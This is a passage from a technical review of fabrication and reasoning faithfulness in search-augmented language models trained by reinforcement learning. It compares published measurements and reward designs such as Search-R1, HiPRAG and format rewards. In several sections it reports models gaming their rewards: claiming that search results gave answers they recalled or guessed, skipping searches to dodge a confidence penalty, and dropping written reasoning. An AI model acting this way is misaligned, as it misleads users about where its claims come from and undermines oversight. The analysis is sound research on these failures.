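The retrieved text contained the answer for 71.8% of the questions the model got right on MuSiQue and 42.9% on Bamboogle. The Bamboogle figure could easily be off by 15 points because the model answered only 35 of that set's 125 questions correctly. The published percentages imply that the program found the answer in the passages for 15 of those 35.

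The two rates come from different training runs, so they wouldn't match exactly even if both had been measured the same way. False alarms probably account for part of the threefold gap, and lenient judging may account for some of the rest. Huang and colleagues' 7.57% may therefore be a low estimate, and if the judge was just as lenient with wrong answers, their overall 16.08% may be low too.

In *Search-G1*, Cheng, Ma and colleagues (2026) had people judge the support for correct answers that their own model gave after searching, and that support scored 84.2%. They trained the model with a reward for relying on retrieved text, so the score can't be applied to Search-R1.

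In Liu, Chen and colleagues' results, only 45.8% of attempts, averaged over the seven sets, retrieved any text containing the answer. When they did, the model still got about a third of the questions wrong. The fabrication rate of 16% is low compared with the 54% of attempts that retrieved no text containing the answer. Either the model often picks a wrong name or date from the passages it has, which makes the answer wrong but grounded, or the GPT judge misses many of the gaps that the model fills from memory. The published results don't show how much each contributes.

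### Steps that make no use of the passages

Xu and colleagues applied their three faithfulness scores to models that other groups had trained and released. The table gives the results as percentages. The think-answer score comes from the substring match, and the other two come from Claude Sonnet 4.5's verdicts.

| Model | Exact match, HotpotQA | Information-think, HotpotQA | Information-think, Natural Questions | Think-search, HotpotQA | Think-answer, HotpotQA |
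|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1-7B | 43.3 | 56.4 | 68.5 | 81.7 | 77.4 |
| ReSearch-7B-Base | 40.6 | 58.6 | 70.7 | 80.8 | 91.2 |
| ReSearch-7B-Instruct | 43.5 | 56.7 | 69.2 | 71.5 | 84.6 |
| DeSA-7B | 42.4 | 16.0 | 25.5 | 25.6 | 48.5 |
| DeSA-3B | 35.2 | 8.1 | 18.2 | 36.1 | 68.8 |

Search-R1 and ReSearch are effectively tied on information-think faithfulness. On HotpotQA, ReSearch-7B-Base scores two points higher than Search-R1 with Claude as the judge, but one point lower with Xu and colleagues' distilled reward model. In both models, more than 40% of the reasoning steps that follow a search on HotpotQA are judged unfaithful.

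DeSA scores far lower, although DeSA-7B is about as accurate as the other 7B models. DeSA-7B reached 42.4% on HotpotQA. Xu and colleagues list a 7B instruct model that Jin and colleagues trained by reinforcement learning without a search engine, and it reached 23.7%. DeSA-7B must therefore be getting many of its answers from the passages it retrieves, which makes it hard to believe that it disregards most of them, as its score of 16.0% would literally mean.

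A more likely explanation is that DeSA writes little about the evidence it uses. A model with very brief reasoning would score low on all three measures, as DeSA-7B does, because its text wouldn't discuss the passages, explain the next query or state the answer. Xu and colleagues describe think-search faithfulness as high in every model they evaluated, which doesn't fit DeSA-7B's score of 25.6%. They don't report reading DeSA's trajectories to find out why it scores so low, so this explanation remains a guess.

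If this is right, a low score means that the written reasoning doesn't show where the answer came from. That makes the answer harder to check, but it isn't evidence that the model invents facts.

For Search-R1-7B, Xu and colleagues extended the measurement to all seven test sets, with the distilled reward model as the judge.

| Test set | Exact match | Information-think faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
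| Natural Questions | 48.2% | 76.2% |
| TriviaQA | 64.1% | 74.5% |
| PopQA | 45.0% | 69.5% |
| HotpotQA | 43.7% | 61.4% |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 38.1% | 34.9% |
| MuSiQue | 20.1% | 44.2% |
| Bamboogle | 42.5% | 65.1% |
| Average | 43.1% | 60.8% |

On average, 73% of steps pass on the three single-hop sets and 51% on the four multi-hop sets. Within the multi-hop group, the pass rate doesn't follow difficulty. Search-R1 gets far more questions right on 2WikiMultiHopQA than on MuSiQue, but a smaller share of its steps pass on 2WikiMultiHopQA. Comparison questions may be part of the reason, since a model can choose between two titles without reading much about either.

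Elsewhere in the paper, the same reward model gave Search-R1-7B lower scores: 71.2% rather than 76.2% on Natural Questions, and 57.5% rather than 61.4% on HotpotQA. Xu and colleagues don't explain the discrepancy. Differences of four or five points between models may therefore mean little, but the gap between Natural Questions and 2WikiMultiHopQA is about eight times that size.

### How 16% and 44% can describe similar models

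The Claude judge failed 44% of Search-R1's steps on HotpotQA, while the GPT judge found fabrication in 16% of Search-R1's attempts. The two Search-R1 models differ in size and training algorithm, but both figures could be true of a single model, since a rate of failed steps is a different measure from a rate of attempts with fabrication.

Counting steps instead of attempts doesn't explain the gap. It should have the opposite effect, because one bad step is enough to spoil an attempt. Suppose each attempt has two reasoning steps after a search, and each step has a 43.6% chance of failing regardless of the other. The share of attempts with at least one failure is then

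$$1 - (1 - 0.436)^2 = 0.68$$

If every failed step were a fabrication, about 68% of attempts would contain one.

Most of the gap must come from differences in what the judges were looking for. Information-think faithfulness also penalises steps that skip or overlook a passage without inventing anything. In 100 attempts with two scored steps each, 87 of the 200 steps would fail. If 16 of those attempts contained one invented fact each, the other 71 failures would be skipped or overlooked passages.

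The GPT judge may also have passed attempts that took only some of their facts from the passages. If Huang and colleagues pooled their test sets, the question mix lowers the fabrication rate further, because more than half of their questions are single-hop. Claude marked 31.5% of Search-R1's steps as failing on Natural Questions, which is single-hop, compared with 43.6% on HotpotQA, which is multi-hop.

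Huang and colleagues' version of Search-R1 may make even less visible use of its passages than the 7B model in the table. They used a later version of the recipe that appears to include a format reward, and Claude marked 76% of the steps as failing in a released 7B model trained with such a reward.

The 16% figure is therefore the better guide to how often a small search model makes something up, though it may be too low. The 44% figure is an estimate of how often the reasoning after a search shows no proper use of the passages.

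### Why these comparisons don't identify a cause

Comparing the released models can't show which training choice caused a difference, because the models differ in several choices at once. Search-R1 and ReSearch differ in their rewards, their training questions and the number of passages per query. Search-R1's training data included HotpotQA, whereas ReSearch was trained only on MuSiQue. Even if the two models score similarly, one choice could have had a harmful effect that another offset.

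DeSA also trains instruct models with GRPO in two stages, whereas the Search-R1 model in the table was trained from a base model with PPO. DeSA's low scores could come from the two stages, the starting model, the prompt or a habit of brief reasoning that has little to do with any reward.

*Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (2026) raises the same objection to comparisons of reasoning models in general. It discusses 12 pairs of systems tested on factual questions. Accuracy improved on both test sets in all four pairs where developers used supervised examples before reinforcement learning, and fell on TriviaQA in all three pairs with reinforcement learning alone. The training data, rewards and optimisation methods changed along with the supervised examples, so the examples may not explain the difference.

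Huang and colleagues' comparison is better controlled, because they used the same starting backbone, retriever and text collection throughout. The difference between 16% and 11% can reasonably be credited to AutoRefine's method as a whole. But AutoRefine combines a distilling step with an extra reward, and either could have lowered the rate, since Huang and colleagues didn't test them separately.

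## When models search and what poor search results do to them

A search model can lack a fact because it never searched for it, or because the search returned the wrong passages. Either way, it can still answer from memory, and a reward based on the final answer gives full credit whenever that answer is right.

### Errors in steps without a search

In *Search Wisely*, Wu and colleagues examined each step of the trajectories that the 7B versions of R1-Searcher and Search-R1 produced on the four multi-hop test sets. They counted needless searches, where the model could give the same answer from memory, and missed searches, where a step without a search gave a wrong answer.

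| | R1-Searcher | Search-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Searches that were needless | 20.2% | 27.7% |
| Steps without a search that were wrong | 63% | 33.98% |

R1-Searcher was wrong in nearly two thirds of the steps where it didn't search, almost twice the rate for Search-R1. Its error rate was especially high on questions where it searched little, exceeding 72% on those where it never searched. Search-R1 also had trouble when it searched a lot. On questions where it ran four searches, it was wrong in 48.70% of the steps where it didn't search. Wu and colleagues suggest that decisions get more complex late in a long attempt, but the questions that lead to four searches may simply be harder.

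These percentages measure correctness, so they are not fabrication rates. When R1-Searcher never searches, nothing it states as fact is grounded in retrieved text. More than a quarter of its steps in those cases are still judged correct, because what it wrote was true.

Wu and colleagues give an example of a true statement of this kind. A 3B model had to name the country of the football club Sul America Esporte Clube. Without searching, it wrote that the club played in a Brazilian league and reasoned that the club was therefore probably in Brazil. Brazil is correct, so the statement would pass the check for missed searches even though the model had retrieved nothing to support it.

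The denominators differ too. The 16% fabrication rate for the 3B Search-R1 model is a share of all attempts, while the 34% here is a share of only the steps where the model didn't search.

### Searches compared with the facts a question needs

MuSiQue lists how many facts each question requires, which gives a rough idea of how many searches a model should run. Wu and colleagues counted how often each model ran fewer searches than that, the same number, or more. Their figures can also be used to calculate how often the answers in each group were right.

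| Searches compared with facts needed | R1-Searcher, share of questions | Right answers in that group | Search-R1, share of questions | Right answers in that group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer | 21.8% | 13% | 8.8% | 20% |
| Same | 67.6% | 32% | 40.0% | 31% |
| More | 10.6% | 17% | 51.2% | 17% |

R1-Searcher ran too few searches on about a fifth of the questions and rarely got those right. A single passage sometimes contains two of the needed facts, but when none did, the model must have supplied at least one fact from memory. Search-R1 ran too few searches less than half as often, which fits its lower error rate in steps without a search.

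Extra searches were also associated with wrong answers. Wu and colleagues treat them as a sign of needless searching, and some probably were needless. But a model has good reason to search again when its first query fails, and a question that several queries fail to resolve is likely to be answered wrongly anyway. On a question like the one about the two films, where Search-R1 invented a release date, searching once more than usual would have been the right choice.

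The same caution applies to the top row. Questions that need four facts give a model more chances to fall short than questions that need two, and they are also harder for other reasons. So the table doesn't show how many of the wrong answers another search would have corrected.

### When the search tool returns nothing useful

Training with an answer reward encourages models to search only as far as searching produces more right answers. In training runs where the search tool was deliberately broken to return random passages, 3B base models stopped searching within about 150 steps, because the irrelevant text led to wrong answers and lowered their reward. When the tool returned no text at all, models generally kept searching for most of training, and some of those trained with PPO searched more than before. An empty result doesn't lower the reward, so training doesn't discourage the model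 from searching again.

It is sensible for a model to stop using a search tool that returns random text, but the model then answers every question from memory. Its answers may be right fairly often, but none of them are grounded in retrieved text.

The accuracy of models trained without a search engine gives an idea of how much a model can retain in this way. Wu and colleagues list a 3B baseline trained by reinforcement learning to answer from memory alone. It averaged 22.9% exact match over the seven test sets, about three quarters of the 30.3% that the original 3B Search-R1 model reached with search.

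Search-R1's whole lead over the model without search comes from single-hop questions. On the three single-hop sets, Search-R1 averaged 47.6% and the model without search averaged 28.5%. On the four multi-hop sets, the model without search was slightly ahead, averaging 18.7% compared with 17.4%. Much of that slight lead comes from Bamboogle, which has only 125 questions, but HotpotQA was the only multi-hop set on which Search-R1 was clearly better.

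For that 3B model, searching did not improve overall accuracy on the questions that most require it. Later training recipes do better. The 3B Search-R1 model that Huang and colleagues retrained averaged 29.4% on the same four multi-hop sets, so a small model can learn to benefit from search on hard questions. But when search improves accuracy only slightly, rewarding correct answers does little to favour a model that looks facts up over one that recalls or guesses them.

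### Misleading passages during training

A search tool that is sometimes wrong is a more realistic problem than one that never works. Huang and colleagues tested the effect of occasional errors by corrupting 5% of the training samples, which would be about 8,500 of their 169,615 questions. They chose questions on obscure topics that the model could already answer from memory, and replaced the correct passages with misleading ones.

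On such a question, the model gets full reward for ignoring the passage and answering correctly from memory, but none for giving the wrong answer the passage supports. The corrupted samples therefore train the model to disregard what it retrieves, and the experiment measures whether it also does so on other questions.

Huang and colleagues compared three existing methods with their own, SOAR, which shows the model its recalled facts and the retrieved passages under separate labels.

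| Method | Fabrication rate, normal training | Fabrication rate, corrupted training | Relative increase | Change in average exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 16.08% | 18.23% | 13% | −3.9 points |
| IKEA | 13.19% | 14.98% | 14% | −3.8 points |
| AutoRefine | 11.45% | 12.96% | 13% | −3.3 points |
| SOAR | 4.05% | 4.38% | 8% | −1.9 points |

Fabrication rose and accuracy fell for every method. Huang and colleagues emphasise that Search-R1's fabrication rate rose by 2.15 percentage points and SOAR's by only 0.33. But SOAR started from a much lower rate, which explains part of that difference. In relative terms, SOAR's rate rose by 8% and those of the three older methods by 13% or 14%, a much smaller gap.

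Accuracy fell more on multi-hop questions. Search-R1 lost 2.5 points on single-hop sets and 5.2 on multi-hop sets, while SOAR lost 0.2 and 3.0. A multi-hop question gives the model several passages to accept or reject, so a slightly greater tendency to reject them may lower accuracy more.

Huang and colleagues also report this experiment inconsistently. For normal training, the accuracy figures match their 7B models, but the fabrication rates match their 3B models. If they measured fabrication with misleading passages at 7B, the increases would combine the effects of the passages and of model size. If they instead measured fabrication at 3B throughout and reported accuracy for a different size, the comparison is sound.

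Even then, the increases are small. They appear to come from one corrupted training run per method, and two runs of the same recipe could differ by a point or two without any corruption. Chance is a less likely explanation because all four rates moved in the same direction. The experiment is reasonable evidence that bad passages in training can make a model rely more on memory, but it gives only a rough estimate of the effect's size.

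### A price on each search

The simplest way to influence when a model searches is to penalize searching. IKEA does this by giving correct answers a bonus that shrinks with each retrieval. The risk is that the model skips searches it needs and fills the gaps from memory.

In Huang and colleagues' results, IKEA fabricated less often overall than Search-R1, but the accuracy figures suggest that it did worse on harder questions.

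| Model | Single-hop average | Multi-hop average |
|---|---|---|
| Search-R1, 3B | 47.7% | 29.4% |
| IKEA, 3B | 51.9% | 27.9% |
| Search-R1, 7B | 51.5% | 34.2% |
| IKEA, 7B | 54.0% | 29.9% |

At both sizes, IKEA did better than Search-R1 on questions that need one fact and worse on questions that need several. We would expect this if the penalty for searching discouraged second and third searches. But IKEA was also trained on a special mix of questions the model can and can't answer from memory, so the penalty may not be the only cause. The fabrication rate covers all questions together, so a fall on questions that need one fact could hide a rise on those that need several.

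SOAR's searches, by contrast, became more frequent early in training and settled at about 1.6 per question. SOAR had the lowest fabrication rate of the methods Huang and colleagues tested. But it differs from IKEA in much more than how often it searches, and its low rate may be partly due to how it places recalled facts next to retrieved ones.

### A reward for confident searches

Wu and colleagues tried a remedy based on the model's confidence about searching. They measured this confidence as the lowest probability the model assigned to any token in the queries it wrote during an attempt.

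Four 3B Search-R1 models answered each question five times, and the attempts with the highest and lowest confidence were compared to test whether this number tracked accuracy. The more confident attempts were more accurate in 10 of the 16 comparisons (four models on four test sets) and tied in the other six. Most of the differences were modest. On HotpotQA, for example, the base model trained with GRPO was right 32.7% of the time in its most confident attempts and 28.9% in its least confident.

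Their method, β-GRPO, changes one condition in the usual reward. A correct answer earns 1 point only if the confidence of the attempt's searches is above a threshold of 0.4. Otherwise the attempt earns 0. A model trained from scratch with this rule failed to learn to search effectively, so they started from a finished 3B Search-R1 model and trained it for 200 more steps. For comparison, they also trained the same starting model for 200 more steps with the usual reward.

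| Result after further training | Ordinary reward | Confidence condition |
|---|---|---|
| Average exact match, seven test sets | 30.9% | 34.4% |
| Searches that were needless | 21.10% | 19.89% |
| Steps without a search that were wrong | 42.04% | 34.71% |

The comparison is well controlled because only the reward differs. The improvement is clearest in the steps without a search, though more than a third of those steps were still wrong.

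The rule also has a gap, because it checks confidence only when the model searches. A correct answer from memory always earns the full point, so a model that is unsure how to phrase a query can avoid the penalty by not searching. Later measurements by the same group, on a 3B instruct model, are consistent with some of this happening. With β-GRPO the model averaged 0.90 searches per TriviaQA question, compared with 1.53 for Search-R1. An average of 0.90 means it answered at least a tenth of the questions without searching.

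### Judging each step during training

Those measurements come from *HiPRAG* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a method that judges every step instead of using the confidence threshold. The model must write its reasoning as marked steps, each with a conclusion, so that a program can tell which steps include a search.

For each search, the program sends the query to the model as a standalone question. If GPT-4.1 mini judges that the answer matches the conclusion the model reached with the passages, the search counts as needless. For each step without a search, GPT-5 mini checks whether the content is true and the logic is sound. If either check fails, the step counts as a missed search. In a manual review of 200 trajectories, these labels were correct 98.3% of the time for needless searches and 95.6% for missed ones.

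The reward for an attempt is then

$$R = 0.8A + 0.2F + 0.4AF \times \frac{\text{good steps}}{\text{all steps}}$$

Here $A$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, $F$ is 1 for the correct format and 0 otherwise, and a good step is one the judges didn't flag. An attempt with a right answer, the correct format and three good steps out of four scores 0.8 + 0.2 + 0.3, or 1.3. An attempt with a wrong answer scores at most 0.2, however good its steps were.

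Wu and colleagues trained six pairs of 3B and 7B models from two families, giving one model in each pair a bonus for good steps. In every pair, the bonus raised accuracy and lowered the error rate of steps without a search. For the 7B model trained with GRPO, that error rate fell from 43.3% to 32.6%. Models also searched less often. A 3B instruct model averaged 1.75 searches per question with HiPRAG, compared with 2.45 for Search-R1.

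Fewer searches therefore didn't lead to more errors in this case. Another experiment on the 3B instruct model shows that the outcome depends on what the reward penalises. Accuracy in the table is the share of answers that contain the reference answer, which is more lenient than exact match.

| Steps that the reward penalises | Accuracy | Needless searches | Wrong steps without a search |
|---|---|---|---|
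| None | 59.3% | 6.1% | 47.5% |
| Needless searches | 58.8% | 4.9% | 52.7% |
| Missed searches | 63.3% | 6.6% | 16.9% |
| Both | 64.1% | 4.9% | 38.1% |

Penalising only needless searches led the model to make more errors from memory and slightly lowered its overall accuracy. Penalising only missed searches cut the error rate by nearly two thirds but slightly increased needless searching. When the penalty for needless searches was added to the one for missed searches, the error rate more than doubled, from 16.9% to 38.1%, and accuracy rose by less than one point. The penalty for missed searches alone looks like the better choice for anyone mainly concerned with false statements from memory.

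These figures are less exact than they look. The model trained only against missed searches could lower its error rate by searching in all but the easiest steps, without becoming more careful in the steps where it doesn't search. Some rates also seem to be based on only a few steps. For the 3B base model without the bonus, the rates are 33.3% on Natural Questions, 66.7% on both TriviaQA and MuSiQue, and 0.0% on Bamboogle, as one would expect from a handful of cases. The published rates of needless searching for the models in the second and fourth rows match on all seven test sets, which looks like a copying error.

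*HiPRAG* also claims in its abstract that needless searches fell from over 27% to 2.3%. The 27% figure comes from *Search Wisely*, where the model kept its earlier reasoning and passages when it tried to answer without the search. In *HiPRAG*'s test, the model sees only the query. When that test is used for both figures, needless searches in the 7B model fell from 5.2% to 2.3%.

### Why a good step may still be ungrounded

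HiPRAG's judges never check a step without a search against the retrieved passages. The method counts a true statement from memory as a good step and a search for the same fact as a waste. It therefore rewards a model for stating a fact from memory instead of looking it up, provided that the model remembers correctly.

Wu and colleagues' example of their format includes such a step. The question is which company makes the graphics cards in the latest PlayStation. In the first step, the model searches, and the printed passage identifies only the console, the PlayStation 5. In the next step, the model states without searching that AMD makes its graphics card. This is true, and HiPRAG would reward it, but a reader could not confirm it from the printed passage.

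This is fabrication under a definition based on grounding, so HiPRAG could lower the error rate of steps without a search while the fabrication rate stayed the same or rose. Wu and colleagues report correctness but not grounding, so their results can't rule this out.

### Estimating how reliable a conclusion is

HiPRAG rewards a correct step equally whether the model knew the answer or guessed it. Sun, Wu and Mao (2026), in *Search When Needed, Proceed When Reliable*, try to separate knowledge from lucky guesses by estimating how likely a conclusion is to be correct given the information the model has at that point.

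Before training, they collected 50,000 points at which a model had decided to search. At each point they had the model write 32 conclusions without the new passages. They recorded how probable the model considered its own words and how often the conclusions were right. Accuracy fell as the model's uncertainty rose, and they fitted a curve that converts uncertainty into an estimated accuracy, here called $R$. During training, the method samples fresh conclusions at each step, reads $R$ off this curve and scores the step:

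$$\text{score without a search} = R - b$$

$$\text{score for a search} = R_{\text{with passages}} - R_{\text{without passages}}$$

The constant $b$ is the curve's value at the average uncertainty of the 50,000 points. If $b$ were 0.5, continuing without a search at an estimated reliability of 0.7 would score 0.2, and continuing at 0.3 would score −0.2. A search that raised the estimate from 0.3 to 0.8 would score 0.5, and one that left the estimate unchanged would score 0. The average score over the attempt, multiplied by 0.2, is added to the rewards for answer and format. Unlike HiPRAG's bonus, this amount is added even when the final answer is wrong.

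This reward changed where a 7B model searched more than how often it searched. Sun and colleagues compared the reward with their own reimplementation of HiPRAG.

| Questions | Searches per question, HiPRAG | Searches per question, Sun and colleagues | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-hop | 1.51 | 1.19 | −20.9% |
| Multi-hop | 2.09 | 2.23 | +6.6% |
| All | 1.76 | 1.64 | −6.8% |

The direction was the same on all seven test sets. This pattern is closer than IKEA's to what a search model should do, because the reduction in searches comes from questions that need only one fact. Average accuracy was 69.3%, compared with 67.2% for HiPRAG. However, the HiPRAG accuracies are identical to those originally published, so they may not come from the reimplemented model whose searches Sun and colleagues counted.

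One of their MuSiQue examples shows how an additional search can prevent a fabricated link. The question requires finding the performer of *Je dis aime*, Matthieu Chedid, and then his father, Louis Chedid. The HiPRAG model combined both steps in one query. The results identified the performer but also included a passage about another musician, Thomas Dutronc, and the model named Dutronc's father as Matthieu Chedid's father. Sun and colleagues' model identified the performer first and then searched for his father.

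Still, the reward measures the model's confidence and has no term for whether a passage supports its claims. A model that confidently recalls a fact scores well without searching, even if no passage contains that fact. A misleading passage can also earn a positive score if it makes the model more confident in a wrong conclusion. This is probably not typical when the search tool works well. Sun and colleagues checked 10,000 searches with an external judge and found that larger gains in estimated reliability generally went with larger gains in accuracy.

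The curve describes the model before training and isn't updated, so it could become outdated as the model changes. If training makes the model more confident without making it more accurate, the method will overestimate how reliable the model's memory is and reward the model for skipping searches it needs.

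## Training experiments with rewards for the answer and its format

HiPRAG and the other methods that adjust when a model searches all supplement a reward for the final answer. Huang and colleagues argue that this outcome reward helps cause fabrication, because the model gets the same reward whether it read the answer in a passage, remembered it or guessed it. They write that earlier researchers mostly attributed fabrication to small models or flawed training data.

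### Five attempts at one question

Suppose a model trained with GRPO attempts the same question five times, which is the group size Huang and colleagues use. Three attempts end in the right answer and two in a wrong one. Exact match scores them 1, 1, 1, 0 and 0, which gives an average of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.49. The advantages are then

$$A_{\text{right}} = \frac{1 - 0.6}{0.49} = +0.82, \qquad A_{\text{wrong}} = \frac{0 - 0.6}{0.49} = -1.22$$

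Suppose also that one of the right answers and one of the wrong answers came from the model's memory.

| Attempt | Answer | Where the answer came from | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right | A retrieved passage | 1 | +0.82 |
| 2 | Right | A retrieved passage | 1 | +0.82 |
| 3 | Right | Memory | 1 | +0.82 |
| 4 | Wrong | A passage about the wrong person | 0 | −1.22 |
| 5 | Wrong | Memory | 0 | −1.22 |

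Attempt 3 resembles the Search-R1 trajectory in which the model named Paris as the place where the Louisiana Purchase was signed. Training reinforces all the text in attempt 3, including the false claim that the search results gave the answer, as strongly as it reinforces the two attempts in which the model read the answer in a passage. Training also discourages attempts 4 and 5 equally, although the model reported its passage accurately in attempt 4 and made something up in attempt 5.

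The ungrounded attempt's advantage depends on the other attempts in its group. If it is the only correct one, its advantage rises from 0.82 to 2. Training therefore reinforces a lucky guess most on questions where every other attempt fails, and these are often questions for which the search engine didn't return the needed passage.

PPO has the same weakness because its critic learns to predict this reward. If an invented sentence tends to lead to a right answer, the reward doesn't train the critic to assign that sentence a lower value.

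### What the argument leaves open

An outcome reward can reinforce fabrication, but it does not follow that it does so on balance. Training reinforces whichever kind of attempt is right more often on the same question. The fabrication rates that Huang and colleagues report for their 3B Search-R1 model imply that about 23% of attempts with fabrication ended in a right answer, compared with about 54% of attempts without it. Averaged over all questions, the outcome reward was therefore higher for attempts without fabrication.

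But that average mixes easy and hard questions, while GRPO compares attempts at a single question. When the search engine returns the needed passage, the model should score higher by reading it than by guessing. When it doesn't, only a guess can earn a reward, because the passages don't contain the answer and "I don't know" earns nothing. We therefore expect outcome rewards to discourage fabrication when search finds the needed passage and encourage it when search doesn't. Huang and colleagues don't split their results in a way that would test this.

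The argument also doesn't show how often ungrounded successes occur. The two estimates so far, 7.57% and 23.1% of right answers, were measured after training. Without rates from before or during training, they don't show whether fabrication rose or fell.

### A reward for correct tags

The best available test of how a reward affects faithfulness is an experiment with a format reward. In *An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents*, Jin, Yoon and colleagues (2025) added this reward to the Search-R1 recipe because base models are poor at following instructions about tags. The search engine receives only queries inside the right tags, so a model that gets the tags wrong can't search.

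Their reward depends on a constant, $\lambda$, which they set at 0.2 for 3B models and 0.4 for 7B models:

| | Correct format | Incorrect format |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 1 | 1 − λ |
| Wrong answer | λ | 0 |

A 7B model receives a reward of 0.4 for a wrong answer in the correct format. The format check covers the order and use of the tags, but not whether the reasoning between them draws on the passages.

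This does not solve the problem of the five attempts. If all five use the correct format, their rewards are 1, 1, 1, 0.4 and 0.4. After GRPO's rescaling, the advantages are still +0.82 for the three successes and −1.22 for the two failures, so the ungrounded success is reinforced as strongly as the grounded ones.

Jin, Yoon and colleagues measured accuracy only. The table shows average exact match over the seven test sets.

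| Starting model | Algorithm | Answer reward only | With format reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B base | PPO | 30.3% | 38.9% |
| 3B base | GRPO | 31.2% | 38.2% |
| 3B instruct | PPO | 32.5% | 33.4% |
| 3B instruct | GRPO | 33.6% | 31.9% |
| 7B base | PPO | 43.1% | 43.4% |
| 7B base | GRPO | 35.0% | 42.0% |
| 7B instruct | PPO | 38.5% | 37.0% |
| 7B instruct | GRPO | 39.6% | 37.8% |

The paper concludes that a format reward consistently improves performance, especially for base models. At these model sizes, the results support this only for base models, since accuracy fell with the format reward in three of the four instruct pairs. The paper also found that a small format reward had little effect, while a very large one led the model to concentrate on format at the expense of answers.

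The gain for the 3B base model is large, and most of it comes from multi-hop questions. PPO raised its average on the four multi-hop sets from 17% to 31%. The original 3B model did no better on those sets than a model without a search engine, possibly in part because it hadn't learned to use the tags reliably.

### The same accuracy with less reasoning

The 7B base model trained with PPO gained almost nothing in accuracy from the format reward. Xu, Wu and colleagues applied their faithfulness scores to the released versions of this model with and without the format reward. The averages over seven test sets are:

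| Score | Answer reward only | With format reward |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 43.1% | 43.6% |
| Think-search faithfulness | 84.6% | 76.4% |
| Information-think faithfulness | 60.8% | 36.3% |
| Think-answer faithfulness | 80.8% | 15.0% |

Information-think and think-answer faithfulness fell on every test set. On Natural Questions, the share of answers that appeared in the last reasoning step dropped from 83.6% to 5.2%.

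Xu, Wu and colleagues read some of the trajectories to find out why. After receiving passages, the model often wrote one sentence about what it needed to find, such as who won the first Nobel Prize in Physics, and searched again without discussing the passages. It tended to repeat this until it reached the search limit and had to answer. Its last reasoning step therefore described what it was looking for and didn't contain the answer.

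The low scores mostly reflect missing reasoning and aren't evidence that the model fabricated more. On Natural Questions, the model answered 49.4% of questions correctly, but only 5.2% of its answers appeared in its last reasoning step. If both figures cover the same attempts, about nine in ten of its correct answers did not appear there. Many of those answers must have come from the retrieved passages, because a 7B base model trained without a search engine answered only 29.7% correctly on the same test set.

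Other experiments confirm that a search model can be accurate without written reasoning. In *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained Search-R1 models with a prompt that specifies searches and an answer but no reasoning. At 7B, average exact match was 42.2%, compared with 40.3% for their own run with the usual prompt. At 3B, it was 29.7%, compared with 28.9%. These gains are no larger than the variation between runs, since their 7B run with the usual prompt finished almost three points below the original Search-R1. But the results show that removing the reasoning did not reduce accuracy.

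If written reasoning does little to make answers more accurate, rewarding correct answers does little to preserve that reasoning or keep it accurate. The amount of reasoning can rise or fall. In one of Xu, Lu and colleagues' runs with the usual prompt, the number of reasoning blocks surged and training collapsed. In the ten steps before the collapse, attempts with more blocks tended to earn higher rewards (a correlation of 0.43), but a stable run showed almost no relationship. Xu, Lu and colleagues suggest that the model was adding reasoning blocks because they happened to accompany reward.

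### How much the format comparison can prove

The fall in faithfulness is too large for the scoring to explain. Xu, Wu and colleagues measured information-think faithfulness on all seven sets with their distilled reward model. Scores from Claude Sonnet 4.5, which judged two of the sets, showed an even larger drop, to about 24% on both. The two measures of think-answer faithfulness give conflicting results for many models, but both gave this one very low scores. On HotpotQA, the substring match passed 12% of its answers and the entailment model passed 2%.

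It is less certain that the format reward caused the fall. The comparison has only one trained model for each reward, and a habit of skipping the reasoning might develop in one run but not in another with the same reward. The two models may also differ in more than their reward. The answer-only figures that Jin, Yoon and colleagues report are identical to those in the original Search-R1 paper, which suggests that they reused the earlier models instead of training new ones.

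ReSearch provides some evidence against a general effect of format rewards. Chen and colleagues also reward correct format, though only with 0.1, and on HotpotQA their 7B base model roughly matches Search-R1 on information-think faithfulness and beats it on think-answer faithfulness. A model trained with a format reward can therefore still write out its reasoning. The format reward of 0.4 that Jin, Yoon and colleagues use at 7B may be part of the problem, but nobody has measured faithfulness at different values of $\lambda$.

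Xu, Wu and colleagues scored only the 7B pair, so the result may also not apply to 3B base models, where the format reward raised accuracy by seven to nine points. A model that starts searching properly has more evidence to rely on, so its fabrication rate could fall even if it wrote less about that evidence.

### Three rewards for a 0.8B model

The other main choice in an outcome reward is between exact match and token-F1. The experiments on this choice mostly measured only accuracy, including those by Song and colleagues and by Xu, Lu and colleagues. The best controlled of these experiments, by Jayadas and colleagues, measured only accuracy and how many answer words appeared in the retrieved passages.

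Jayadas and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-0.8B on MuSiQue with GRPO, using five attempts per question. They compared exact match, token-F1, and token-F1 with a format floor as rewards. The format floor gives 0.1 for a wrong answer in the correct format, as in ReSearch. They trained the model with each reward on three random seeds and kept everything else the same. For each run, the table shows average exact match over the seven test sets at the best checkpoint from the first 180 training steps, the most that all nine runs completed.

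| Reward | Seed 42 | Seed 43 | Seed 44 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token-F1 with format floor | 32.2% | 29.2% | 30.8% | 30.7% |
| Token-F1 | 31.3% | 28.3% | 31.8% | 30.5% |
| Exact match | 30.1% | 26.4% | 24.9% | 27.1% |

The exact-match reward came last at every seed, even though the test is also scored by exact match. If the choice of reward made no difference, exact match would come last every time with a probability of 1 in 27. The probability that any one of the three rewards would do so is 1 in 9, so the evidence is suggestive but not strong. Jayadas and colleagues also chose each checkpoint by its score on the test questions, and they acknowledge that only the gap at seed 44 is clearly larger than the error this could introduce.

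The ranking changed somewhat with longer training. The seed 44 runs continued for about 310 steps. By then, exact match had risen to 31.8%, passing token-F1 with the format floor (30.9%). Token-F1 alone reached 35.2%, the study's best result, up from 9.2% before training. Exact match may therefore improve results more slowly at first without being a permanently worse reward.

### Why exact match fell behind

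Jayadas and colleagues suggest that exact match gives a weak model too little to learn from. Suppose five attempts at the perfume question all miss the reference answer, "McComb, Mississippi", but one answers "McComb". Exact match scores all five at 0, so the model learns nothing from them under GRPO. Token-F1 gives "McComb" partial credit, which raises that attempt's advantage to 2. Even a very small partial score would have the same effect, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation.

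They didn't record how often all five attempts received the same reward, so they couldn't test this explanation directly. Exact match produced the smallest weight updates at every seed, which is consistent with the explanation.

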